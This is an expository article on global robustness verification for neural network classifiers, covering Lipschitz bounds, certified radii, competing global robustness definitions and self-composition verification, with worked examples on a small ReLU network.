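# Global robustness of neural networks and certified bounds on their Lipschitz constants

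## What a global guarantee is and the mathematics it needs

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. A robustness guarantee is a proof that small changes to the input cannot change the output by much, or cannot change which class scores highest. A local guarantee covers only the surroundings of one particular input, while a global guarantee covers the whole input domain. Many global guarantees rely on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. Computing this constant exactly is hard for all but small networks, so much of the research in this field aims to prove upper bounds on it.

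### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

Interest in such proofs grew out of an experiment on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output a chosen wrong class. They found a hard-to-see change that worked for every image they tried, on networks for handwritten digits and for photographs. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

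Random testing would have missed nearly all of these adversarial examples. On one of the digit networks, optimized changes with an average size of 0.058 (the root mean square over pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1) caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that sampling around an image rarely hits. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, that a set of known test cases gives no information about perturbations outside it.

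The usual response is to prove something about a whole neighbourhood of an input. A classifier f is locally robust at x with radius ε if, as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) puts it formally,

argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score and ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. A proof of this covers infinitely many inputs at once, which no amount of sampling can do. But they all lie around one x.

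Proving local robustness at many test points does not establish global robustness. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) gives three reasons: the input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover in practice, robustness in the checked neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in the others, and each check takes noticeable time. As an example of the first reason, a digit image has 784 pixels. If each neighbourhood allows every pixel to move by 0.1 either way, covering all possible images takes 5 to the power 784 neighbourhoods, or roughly 10 to the power 548.

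The global property also has a different logical form. Local robustness fixes a reference input and varies the other one, whereas global robustness, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) stresses, is a relation between several runs of the network. Both inputs vary. (Stating it takes some care, because no classifier that uses more than one class on a connected domain can keep its class constant between all pairs of nearby inputs.)

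### Networks and norms

The networks here are mostly feed-forward ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of the result; the last layer omits the ReLU. With K layers,

f(x) = W_K ReLU(W_(K−1) … ReLU(W_1 x + b_1) … + b_(K−1)) + b_K.

Each ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off when it is negative. The activation pattern at a given network input is the set of neurons that are on. Wherever the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant.

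A network with two inputs, three neurons and one output is small enough to check by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 0.1) − ReLU(−x1 − 0.1) + ReLU(x2).

The running network has first weight matrix W1 = [[1, 0], [−1, 0], [0, 1]], with one row per neuron, biases (−0.1, −0.1, 0), and output weights w = (1, −1, 1). At the input (1, 1) the neurons return 0.9, 0 and 1, so f = 1.9. The bounds from every later method can be compared on this network.

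"Small change" needs a unit of measurement. The p-norm of a vector x is

‖x‖_p = (|x1|^p + … + |xn|^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute entries, and for p = ∞ it is, by convention, the largest absolute entry. For images, a limit on the ∞-norm lets every pixel change a little, while a limit on the 2-norm restricts the total change.

The operator norm of a matrix A is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, or the maximum of ‖Ax‖_p over all x with ‖x‖_p = 1. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) lists the standard cases. The operator norm is the largest column sum of absolute entries for p = 1, the largest row sum of absolute entries for p = ∞, and the largest singular value, called the spectral norm, for p = 2. The absolute column sums of W1 are 2 and 1, so its norm is 2 for p = 1. Every absolute row sum is 1,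 so its norm is 1 for p = ∞. W1ᵀW1 is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and the spectral norm of W1 is the square root of the larger entry, √2 ≈ 1.414.

### The Lipschitz constant as the steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant of f on a domain is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain.

A Lipschitz constant is global if the domain is the whole input space and local if it is a small region around one input. For a linear map, the constant is the operator norm. The definition is awkward to use directly for a network because it involves all pairs of points. Derivatives are easier to work with because they involve one point at a time.

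We start with a smooth f that has a single output, and measure its gradient g by the dual norm ‖g‖*, the largest value of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ = 1. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm and the ∞-norm are each other's duals. We write G for the supremum of the gradient's dual norm over a convex domain. Then the Lipschitz constant L equals G, and the proof has two parts.

- Join x to y by a straight segment. At each point of it, f changes at the rate ∇f·(y − x), which is at most G‖y − x‖. Integrating along the segment gives |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ G‖y − x‖, so L ≤ G.
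- At any point z, take a tiny step in the unit direction v that makes ∇f(z)·v largest. The change in f divided by the length of the step tends to ‖∇f(z)‖*, so L is at least that large. This holds at every z, hence L ≥ G.

With several outputs, the Jacobian (the matrix of all partial derivatives) replaces the gradient, and its operator norm replaces the dual norm.

A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, where some neuron switches on or off. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved the equality for nonsmooth functions using Clarke's generalized Jacobian. At a kink, this is the set of all limits of Jacobians from nearby smooth points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Because a norm is convex, it reaches its maximum over this set at one of the limits. Bhowmick and colleagues conclude from this that a search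 for the Lipschitz constant can skip the kinks and check only the linear regions.

Software can still return the wrong slope there. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0 and therefore returns 2 at x = 0. They also show that the set of networks that can have this error has measure zero in parameter space, so a network with generic weights is safe. The offsets of 0.1 keep the running network out of this set, because without them its first two neurons would switch on the same line.

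The domain has to be convex, a condition that is easy to overlook. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment from x to y, which has to stay inside the set. Without convexity, the result can fail. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 below x = 0 and 1 above x = 1, so on the union of the intervals (−1, 0) and (1, 2) its gradient is zero everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) assumes a convex domain in the smooth case. Its version for functions with kinks assumes that the function itself is convex, which most ReLU networks are not. Jordan and Dimakis's proof does not need that assumption.

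For the running network, the lines x1 = −0.1, x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0 divide the plane into six regions. To the right of x1 = 0.1, the first neuron is on and f has slope 1 in x1. To the left of x1 = −0.1, the second neuron is on and its two minus signs cancel, so the slope in x1 is again 1. In the strip between these lines, both neurons are off and f does not depend on x1. The third neuron adds slope 1 in x2 where x2 > 0 and nothing where x2 < 0. The gradient is therefore (1, 1) in the upper left and upper right regions, (1, 0) in the lower left and lower right, (0, 1) in the upper part of the strip and (0, 0) in the lower part.

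The steepest gradient is (1, 1), so the Lipschitz constant is √2 for changes measured in the 2-norm, 2 for the ∞-norm and 1 for the 1-norm. Three neurons have eight conceivable activation patterns, but the first two neurons are never on together, since x1 cannot be both above 0.1 and below −0.1. If they could be, the gradient would reach (2, 1), with length √5 ≈ 2.236, so a method that does not exclude this case will overestimate the constant.

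### From a margin to a radius

A bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes a robustness certificate through the margin M, the highest class score minus the second highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores in the 2-norm, no perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can change the predicted class.

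To prove this, let δ be the perturbation, a the change it causes in the top score, and c the change it causes in the score of some rival class. The gap between the two scores was at least M, so it is now at least M − |a| − |c|. Since a and c are two entries of the vector of score changes, whose norm is at most L‖δ‖, we have a² + c² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit, |a| + |c| is largest when |a| = |c|, and then it is √2·L‖δ‖. The gap therefore stays positive as long as √2·L‖δ‖ < M, and the same argument works for every rival.

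Suppose a classifier returns the scores 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and has a proven bound L ≤ 2. The margin is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8/(2√2) ≈ 0.283. Brau and colleagues give the formula for other norms, replacing √2 with 2 for the ∞-norm and with 1 for the 1-norm.

Because L is global, the bound depends only on the weights and has to be computed only once. The radius for any input, tested or not, can then be calculated from the scores of a single run. The radius varies between inputs and shrinks to zero at the boundary between classes. It certifies only stability, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong at x is certified to stay wrong nearby.

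If the sign of a single score f decides between two classes, the certified radius is |f(x)|/L, without the factor √2. Suppose the network in the running example chooses class A when f > 0 and class B otherwise. At (1, 1) the score is 1.9 and L = √2, so the certified radius is 1.9/√2 ≈ 1.343. The nearest input in class B is (0.1, 0), at distance √1.81 ≈ 1.345, so the certified radius is almost as large as possible.

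The certified radius is not always so close to the true distance. At (0.5, −1) the score is 0.4 and the global constant certifies a radius of 0.283, although the nearest class-B input is 0.4 away. The slope around this point is only 1, so the local constant would give exactly 0.4. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) explains that a global constant has to hold even for distant pairs of inputs, so it can miss how the network behaves locally. However, the local constant has to be recalculated for every input.

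### Why the bound must lie above the true constant

Because L is in the denominator, overestimating it gives a radius that is too small but still correct, while underestimating it may give a false one.

Suppose we estimate the Lipschitz constant of the running example network by measuring gradients, and all the sampled inputs have x2 < 0. The steepest slope in the sample is 1, and nothing in the sample shows that the network is steeper elsewhere. Dividing by 1 instead of √2 gives a false certified radius of 1.9 at (1, 1), which extends well past the class-B input at distance 1.345.

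A slope found this way is an attained lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which may be larger. It helps in judging how much an upper bound overshoots, but it cannot support a guarantee, however many samples are used. The same is true of CLEVER, which Bhowmick and colleagues class as heuristic because it approximates the constant from samples with extreme value theory. Tsuzuku and colleagues reject gradient sizes and approximated local constants for the same reason.

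A certified radius can be much smaller than the perturbation an attack needs to fool the network. For an image classifier trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012, equivalent to changing several pixels by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The median perturbation that an attack needed was 0.97. The true distance to the nearest error lies somewhere between these two figures.

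In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples and proposed assessing a network's fragility from the norms of its layers. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits them with what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the product of the layers' spectral norms. For AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, the bounds on the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. A large bound may come from a fragile network or from a loose calculation on a steadier one. Brau and colleagues therefore claim too much when they treat AlexNet's large bounds as an explanation of why imperceptible changes can move the scores so far.

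## Stating a global robustness property that a classifier can satisfy

The certified radius around an input shrinks to zero at the boundary between two classes. This causes trouble for the most natural global property, which requires the same radius everywhere:

class(x) = class(y) for all x and y in the domain with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε,

where class(x) is the class with the highest score at x. On a connected domain, only a classifier that gives every input the same class has this property. Researchers have proposed several weaker properties in its place. They differ in which pairs of inputs they exempt, and a useless classifier can satisfy most of them.

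### Why no useful classifier is robust at every input

Suppose a classifier puts input a in class A and input b in class B. If the domain is convex, it contains the straight segment from a to b. If we divide this segment into equal steps shorter than ε, at least one step must have ends in different classes, because the class is A at a and B at b. The ends of that step are two inputs less than ε apart that the classifier puts in different classes. This argument works for every ε > 0.

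If the domain is connected but not convex, the walk may have to bend, but a suitable walk still exists. The set of points reachable from a in steps shorter than ε is open, because everything within ε of a reachable point is also reachable. The set of unreachable points is open for the same reason. A connected domain does not split into two non-empty open sets, so b is reachable.

The running network, which assigns class A where f > 0 and class B elsewhere, has such a step on the way from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The score is 0.05 at (0.05, 0.05), which gives class A, and 0 at (−0.05, −0.05), which gives class B. These points are only 0.141 apart.

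Rounding the inputs does not help much. If each pixel has 256 possible values, the walk can change one pixel by one level at a time, so the property fails whenever ε is large enough to permit one such change. For smaller ε, the property holds only because no two different images are within ε of each other.

A classifier that predicts more than one class can still be globally robust if its input domain consists of separate pieces. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier fairness verifiers that divide the inputs by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same piece. A network can pass if its predicted class depends only on the categories. An image classifier cannot pass this way, because its classes have to depend on continuous pixel values.

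### Limiting the change in the scores

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, left the class out of the definition and limited the change in the scores. If f_i is the score of class i, their property on an input region D is

|f_i(x) − f_i(y)| < η for every class i and all x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε.

They call this (δ, ε)-global robustness, where δ is the distance between inputs and ε is the change in score. The formula above uses η for the change in score so that ε can mean the input distance throughout.

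A classifier can satisfy this definition even at its decision boundaries, because two scores can cross while each changes very little. The definition also needs only one distance for the whole region. Local robustness needs a distance chosen for each point because, as Katz and colleagues point out, a point deep inside a class should tolerate larger changes than a point near its edge.

If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of every score, then each score differs by at most Lε between two inputs at distance ε or less, so the property holds for every η above Lε. It may fail at η = Lε because the property requires a strict inequality. For the running network and ε = 0.1, Lε is √2 · 0.1 ≈ 0.141, so the property holds for η = 0.15. It fails for η = 0.14, because two points in the upper right region that are 0.1 apart in the direction (1, 1) differ by about 0.141 in score.

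The converse is false: the property at one fixed ε does not bound the slope at smaller scales. Consider the one-input network

h(x) = 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.001),

which is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 0.1 at x = 0.001 and stays there. No two inputs differ by more than 0.1 in score, so h satisfies the property with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.15, just as the running network does. But its Lipschitz constant is 100. An input change of 0.001 can move h by 0.1, whereas it moves the running network by at most 0.0014. Larger distances are less of a problem. On a convex region, k steps of length ε cover a distance of kε, so the score changes by less than kη.

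*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* criticises score-based definitions because users of a classifier care about whether the class changes. Katz's property does guarantee that the class stays the same if the margin at x is at least 2η, because the top score falls by less than η and every other score rises by less than η. But η means little without the margins. Dividing all scores by 1,000 makes every change in score 1,000 times smaller without changing any decision, so rescaling alone can make a fragile classifier satisfy the property.

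The choice of D determines how the property applies to meaningless inputs. For a controller that takes a few physical measurements, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, a box of plausible values can describe the inputs the network will receive fairly well. A box of possible pixel values describes images poorly, because almost every point in it is noise.

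### Adding an option to abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, kept the class in the definition and gave the classifier an extra output, ⊥, by which it declines to name a class. A classifier F is ε-globally robust in their sense if

F(x) = F(y) or F(x) = ⊥ or F(y) = ⊥, for all x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε.

A walk from class A to class B no longer produces a violation if it passes through a band of points labeled ⊥ that is too wide to cross in a single step of length ε.

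Their construction adds such bands to any network for which certified Lipschitz bounds are available. Let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i, let y_i be the scores at an input x, and let j be the class with the highest score. The extra output has the score

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all classes i ≠ j.

The classifier outputs class j if y_j is above y_⊥, and ⊥ otherwise.

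Suppose two classes have scores 5 and 3, with K = 2 for each. If ε = 0.3, then y_⊥ = 3 + 4 · 0.3 = 4.2, which is below 5, so the classifier outputs the first class. If ε = 0.6, then y_⊥ = 3 + 4 · 0.6 = 5.4, which is above 5, so the classifier abstains. The output changes at ε = 0.5, the margin of 2 divided by K_i + K_j = 4.

Leino and colleagues proved two theorems about the construction. The first is that whenever the classifier does not abstain, it outputs the same class as the original network, and the original network is ε-locally robust at that input. As with the certified radius, this holds because y_⊥ already allows for the largest fall in the top score and the largest rise in a rival class's score within distance ε.

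By the second theorem, a classifier built with ε/2 in the formula is ε-globally robust. If it were not, there would be two inputs x and y, at most ε apart, with different output classes A and B. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The original network would then have to put the midpoint in class A, by local robustness at x, and in class B, by local robustness at y, which is impossible. By the same argument, any two inputs that are locally robust at radius ε and have different classes must be more than 2ε apart.

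For the running network, let class A have the score f and class B the constant score 0. Their Lipschitz bounds are √2 and 0. To obtain global robustness at ε = 0.2, we use 0.1 in the formula, so the classifier abstains wherever |f| ≤ 0.141. In the upper left region, where the slope is √2, the band where it outputs ⊥ is exactly 0.2 wide. Where x2 is negative, the band extends from x1 = −0.241 to x1 = 0.241, more than twice the necessary width, because the formula uses the global bound of √2 even though the slopes there are smaller.

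The sum K_i + K_j can also overestimate how fast the gap between two scores can change, because it allows for the scores moving in opposite directions as fast as their bounds permit. Suppose the scores 5 and 3 come from the functions 2x + 5 and 2x + 3 at x = 0. Each function has Lipschitz constant 2, but the gap between them never changes, so no perturbation can alter the class. Leino and colleagues therefore also give a tighter version, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference y_j − y_i directly. In this example that constant is 0 and the classifier never abstains.

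A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who proves that a classifier is globally robust therefore also needs to report its certified robust accuracy, which here is the share of test inputs it labels correctly without abstaining. Training can raise this share by treating ⊥ as a wrong answer.

The definition covers noise images, but a classifier can satisfy it whether it gives them a class or ⊥. The bounds K_i must also hold on noise, so a network that is steep only on noise will have larger bounds and abstain more often on real images. The guarantee applies only to the classifier with the extra output ⊥. If an engineer discards ⊥ and deploys the original network, nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary will still get different classes.

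### Requiring stability only for confident predictions

A threshold on confidence can exempt the boundary without an extra output. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, confidence means the margin, and a classifier is robust for a class c at threshold δ if

margin(x) ≥ δ implies class(x′) = class(x)

for every input x in class c and every permitted perturbation x′ of x. The perturbations can be small changes to all pixels, but also shifts, changes in brightness or a blackened patch. In a targeted version, the designer names the changes of class that matter. It may be acceptable for a perturbed dog to become a cat, for example, but not a truck.

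Raising δ makes the property easier to satisfy because it covers fewer inputs. The paper therefore looks for the smallest δ for which the property holds, and its program VHAGaR computes upper and lower bounds on that value. For the network in the running example and changes of length up to 0.1, the value is 0.141. Inputs with a larger margin keep their class, and for any smaller δ there is a counterexample in the upper left region.

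In this example the critical value equals Lε, the threshold that the Lipschitz constant gives. In other networks the critical value can be much lower, because only slopes near a boundary between classes affect it, and the steepest slope may be elsewhere.

Athavale and colleagues measured confidence in 2024 by the softmax function, which turns the scores z_1, …, z_n into positive numbers that add up to 1:

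softmax_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n)).

The confidence conf(x) is the largest of these numbers. Their property for a threshold τ is

conf(x) > τ implies class(x) = class(y), for all x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε.

This definition is asymmetric, because only one of the two inputs has to be confident. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, proposed a symmetric one:

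conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ imply class(x) = class(y), for all x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε.

They give the example of a dog photograph that a network classifies correctly with 95% confidence. When a few pixels change, the network outputs "cat" with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. They consider such a pair acceptable if the surrounding system rejects every prediction with confidence below 80%, for instance by passing it to a person.

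A one-input network with the scores x and 0 can satisfy the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one for the same ε. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when |x| is greater than ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.099. The confident regions of the two classes are therefore about 2.197 apart, and the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because the network confidently assigns the input 1.1 to the first class but assigns −0.4, at distance 1.5, to the second class with a confidence of 0.60.

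The factor of two between 1.099 and 2.197 is general. A confidence above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of every difference between two scores, the asymmetric property is certified for ε up to ln(τ/(1 − τ))/L. The symmetric property holds for twice that distance, because the difference between two scores has to change from above ln(τ/(1 − τ)) to below −ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

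The symmetric property is the abstention property of Leino and colleagues for a classifier that outputs ⊥ whenever its confidence is τ or less. It is therefore useful only if the deployed system withholds those predictions. Even then, an attacker can perturb an input that the system would have rejected into one that it accepts, possibly with the wrong class. The asymmetric property excludes this attack because it requires a confident prediction to agree with the prediction for every neighbour, including the unperturbed input that the system never received.

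The symmetric property has proved easier to verify. On a network that recognises human activity from 561 sensor inputs, Athavale and colleagues proved it in 2026 for τ = 0.9 and changes of up to 0.01 in each input, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their attempt to prove the asymmetric property ran out of time, so that property may be false or harder to prove. At τ = 0.6 they found a counterexample to the symmetric property. The same counterexample disproves the asymmetric property, which their experiments had left open at that threshold, because two confident neighbours with different classes violate both definitions.

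A classifier that is never confident satisfies all of these properties. If we return to the example with scores x and 0, restrict x to the interval from −5 to 5, and divide both scores by 10, every decision stays the same, but the confidence never exceeds about 0.62. At τ = 0.75, both softmax definitions then hold for every ε, but they don't guarantee robustness at any input.

Athavale and colleagues recognised this risk in 2024. They argued that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and left the matter to research on calibration, which tries to match confidence to accuracy. But their own results show why each proof needs checking. For a network trained on German credit data, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and described the network as robust for all input distances once the confidence reaches 0.75. Taken literally, this means that no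 input reaches that confidence. If the distance limit covers the whole domain and even one input is that confident, robustness requires every other input to have the same class, but the counterexamples show that the network predicts both classes.

Thresholds near 0.5 cause another problem in two-class networks, where every input except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5. At τ = 0.5 the asymmetric property therefore reduces to the impossible one, which only a network with a single class on each connected piece of its domain can satisfy. Athavale and colleagues report proofs for confidence values "above 0.5" on two-class networks for income and law-school data. If that range begins at 0.5 itself, changing a continuous feature never changes the class in these networks.

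The simplest safeguard against an empty guarantee is to find a confident input. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues looked for one in each of their benchmarks and found one in all of them except the aircraft collision-avoidance network, whose guarantee may be empty. For the symmetric property, the check should find confident inputs in at least two classes, because no pair can violate the property if only one class ever passes the threshold.

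All three confidence-based definitions treat noise images the same as real ones. A single noise image with a large margin, close to an image of another class, can raise the smallest valid δ for every real image too. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* accepts this because the meaningful inputs usually have no formal description. A proof for all inputs covers the meaningful ones without having to identify them.

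### Restricting the property to meaningful inputs

In the doctoral thesis *Coverage Testing and Global Verification of Deep Learning Systems*, Sun explains why such a description is hard to write. If simple constraints could define which inputs belong to a class, nobody would need a neural network to recognise them.

A trained image generator can take the place of a written description. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use one generator G_c for each class c, which turns a vector z of random noise into an image of that class. Their classifier is robust if, for each class c,

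P( class(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability over the random choice of z. Unlike the definitions above, this one requires the correct class, so a classifier with the same output everywhere fails. The impossibility argument does not apply either, because a walk through the outputs of one generator never has to leave its class.

The property exempts a share δ of the generated images and everything that the generators do not produce. This is a large exemption, because a digit with a faint pattern of altered pixels, like the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues, will usually not be among the outputs of a generator trained on ordinary digits. The property is even easier to satisfy if the generator's outputs vary little. It also measures distance between noise vectors, and Fijalkow and Gupta note that two close vectors may give images that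 are further apart.

Some generated images are also not meaningful. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who could identify 96 of them, so even a perfect classifier would need a δ of about 0.04. The choice of generator can also affect the results. Two generators trained on separate halves of a large digit collection gave similar results, but one small classifier, with 99.79% accuracy on the test set, scored 98.89% on images from a generator trained on ordinary digits and 92.82% when the generator's training data included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. These figures are for unperturbed images. Fijalkow and Gupta did not measure robustness itself because that would have taken tens of thousands of local checks, each lasting from dozens of seconds to a few minutes.

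*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, programs that make random choices. Its guarantee is also statistical, meaning that it can allow a small share of exceptions and has a small chance of being wrong.

Another approach restricts the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class. In *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) allow boundaries between classes but forbid two shapes in which they expect adversarial examples. One is a small island, a connected region of one class that fits inside a ball of radius less than R. The other is a spike, which they detect by drawing a ball around a region and checking whether the region's class fills less than a fraction r of the ball. On a line, a stretch of class B 0.02 wide in the middle of class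 A is an island of radius 0.01, and it violates the property if R is larger than 0.01.

This definition gives no distance within which the class stays the same. A network can satisfy it with a smooth boundary in entirely the wrong place, and can fail it because a class really is small. The user also has to choose R and r, and almost any network would fail if they were large enough.

*DeepGlobal* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2022) continues this line of work. It describes a framework that identifies the boundaries that take effect when the network runs, then searches along them for inputs that are not noise. A boundary with such an input on it is open to attack. *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) fully specifies the framework for Z3, a solver for logical constraints. The framework aims to find all dangerous regions, not only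 those near test samples, but what counts as dangerous depends on how the user separates noise from real inputs.

### Choosing a definition

A classifier that confidently outputs the same class for every input satisfies every property in the table except the generator-based one, so checking those properties cannot replace measuring accuracy. The third column lists other ways a property can hold without being useful.

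| Property | Guarantee | How it can be empty | Noise inputs | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded score change | No score changes by η or more within distance ε | All scores are tiny | Included, unless D leaves them out | The scores themselves matter, as in a controller |
| Abstention | Inputs within ε never get two different classes | The classifier always abstains | Included, but ⊥ is allowed | The system can decline to answer and a Lipschitz bound is available |
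| Margin threshold | Inputs with margin δ or more keep their class | No input reaches δ | Included, and can raise δ | The user wants to know what margin is safe against a given perturbation |
| Asymmetric confidence | A confident class is shared by all neighbours | No input is confident | Included | The system also acts on low-confidence predictions |
| Symmetric confidence | Two confident neighbours have the same class | Fewer than two classes reach the threshold | Included | The system rejects low-confidence predictions |
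| Generator-based | Most generated images keep the correct class when the noise vector changes slightly | The generator produces little variety | Mostly excluded | A statistical guarantee on realistic inputs is enough |
| Region shape | No class has small islands or thin spikes | R and r are too small to flag anything | Included in the 2020 definition, excluded by DeepGlobal | The user is searching for suspicious regions |

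## Proving global robustness directly on pairs of inputs

The most direct way to prove a global robustness property is to search exhaustively for two inputs that violate it. If the search finds no such pair, the property holds. Both inputs range over the whole domain, which makes the search much harder than it is for local robustness. Most progress since 2022 has come from tracking how the network's runs on the two inputs are related.

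### Turning two runs into one query

A safety property is one that a single run of a program can refute. For example, "the confidence is always above 0.6" is disproved by one input with a lower confidence. Local robustness is also a safety property, because a single run on a perturbed input can give a different class from that of the fixed reference input.

Global robustness compares a network's scores at two inputs, so showing a violation requires two runs. Athavale and colleagues therefore class it as a two-safety property.

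Most verification tools for neural networks can only handle one run. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues got around this with self-composition, a technique that researchers also use to check whether programs leak secret information. They place two copies of the network f side by side and treat them as one larger network, which takes the pair (x, x′) and returns the pair (f(x), f(x′)). The negation of the robustness property then becomes an ordinary list of constraints on this product network. For the asymmetric confidence property, the list is

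- ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,
- conf(x) > τ,
- class(x) ≠ class(x′).

A solver looks for values that satisfy all three constraints. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the network has the property.

The running network shows both outcomes. All the tools in this section can measure distance by the ∞-norm, so that each coordinate can change by at most ε. Let ε = 0.1, and suppose we want a pair with f(x) ≥ 0.15 and f(x′) ≤ 0, so that x is in class A with some margin and x′ is in class B. One solution is x = (−0.5, 0.6) and x′ = (−0.6, 0.5), with scores of 0.2 and 0. If we raise the required score to 0.21, there is no solution, because the network's Lipschitz constant for the ∞-norm is 2, so the score can change by at most 0.2.

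### Solving the doubled network exactly

The 2024 work used Marabou, a solver that combines a variant of the simplex algorithm for linear constraints with case distinctions for each ReLU. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer. But using two copies of the network squares the number of possible cases. A network with 15 ReLUs has up to 2^15, or 32,768, activation patterns, so two copies have up to about a billion combinations. A solver can rule out most of these in bulk, but in the worst case the number it must check still grows at that rate.

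Marabou cannot represent the softmax function, which defines the confidence. Athavale and colleagues replaced it with an approximation made of 35 straight segments and proved that, for n classes, the result is too low by at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ,

where δ is the error of the segments, set to 0.005. With two classes the total error is only 0.01, but with five it is 3/9 + 0.01 ≈ 0.34. To prove robustness at a confidence threshold of 0.9 for a five-class network, the tool therefore has to prove it for the approximate network at a threshold of about 0.56, which is a much stronger claim and may well be false.

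The networks in these experiments had two classes and, according to the 2024 paper, up to 50 neurons. Three of the four robustness studies took at most 50 seconds per query. Solving time varied widely for a related fairness query, which tested whether changing a person's recorded ethnicity could change a confident prediction of reoffending. The solver found a counterexample in 26 seconds at a confidence threshold of 0.99, but took 171 minutes to prove that none exists at 0.999.

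### Why separate bounds fail

Verifiers for larger networks usually compute a range for each neuron's output, layer by layer, instead of making exact case distinctions. The range is guaranteed to contain the output but may be too wide. Applying this method to each copy of the network separately gives very poor bounds on the difference between the two copies' outputs.

Suppose the running network's inputs lie between −1 and 1. The score then lies between −0.9 and 1.9. If we know only that two runs have scores in this range, the scores could differ by as much as 2.8. The true limit for ε = 0.1 is 0.2. The calculation gives a larger limit because it doesn't use the fact that the two inputs are close together.

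More elaborate ranges can have the same defect. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues gave the example of the network ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with inputs between 0 and 1. Because the second ReLU may be on or off, their method replaces it with a linear expression plus an error term between −0.5 and 0.5. Two copies of the network have separate error terms, so subtracting one copy from the other leaves a possible difference of up to 1 either way, even if both receive the same input and the true difference is zero.

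The remedy is to give the difference its own variable at every neuron and carry it through the network. At a linear layer, the biases cancel and the differences are multiplied by the weights. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so if the inputs to its two copies differ by Δx, their outputs differ by an amount Δy between 0 and Δx.

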